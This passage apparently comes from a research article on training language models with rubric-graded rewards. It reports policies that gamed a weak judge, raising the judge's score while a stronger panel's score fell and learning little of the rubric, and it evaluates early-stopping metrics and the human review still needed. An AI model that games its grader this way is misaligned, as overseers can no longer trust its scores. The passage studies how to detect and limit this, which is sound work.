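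In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's. Across three sizes of policy in medicine, stopping at the gap's best value would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak. Stopping at the weak judge's highest score would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The benefit was small in these runs. It could have been much larger in the science runs of Yang and colleagues, which lost more than 20 points after their peak, but nobody has reported the gap for those.

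The same experiment shows how little of the rubric the model had learned. When the untrained model had the rubric in its prompt, the panel scored it 0.75 in medicine. After training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric in its prompt.

The gap can't show what a rubric omits, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though graders without a rubric preferred the original model's answers.

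### The human work that remains

Stronger judges, dropout and early stopping require no further human work, and in the experiments that changed the rubrics, models rewrote them. Specialists can add the most where a rubric omits something. They can describe faults that a model would not predict and set the criteria that a model is not allowed to revise.

People may also have to check whether a remedy has worked. Most of these experiments relied on a more capable model to show that the score no longer reflected the quality of the answers. A company training the most capable model has no such grader, and a panel of its rivals' models may miss the same problems as its own model. Specialists would then have to compare answers from early and late in training without seeing the rubric. At ten minutes per answer, reading 100 answers from each of five points in a training run would take about 83 hours.
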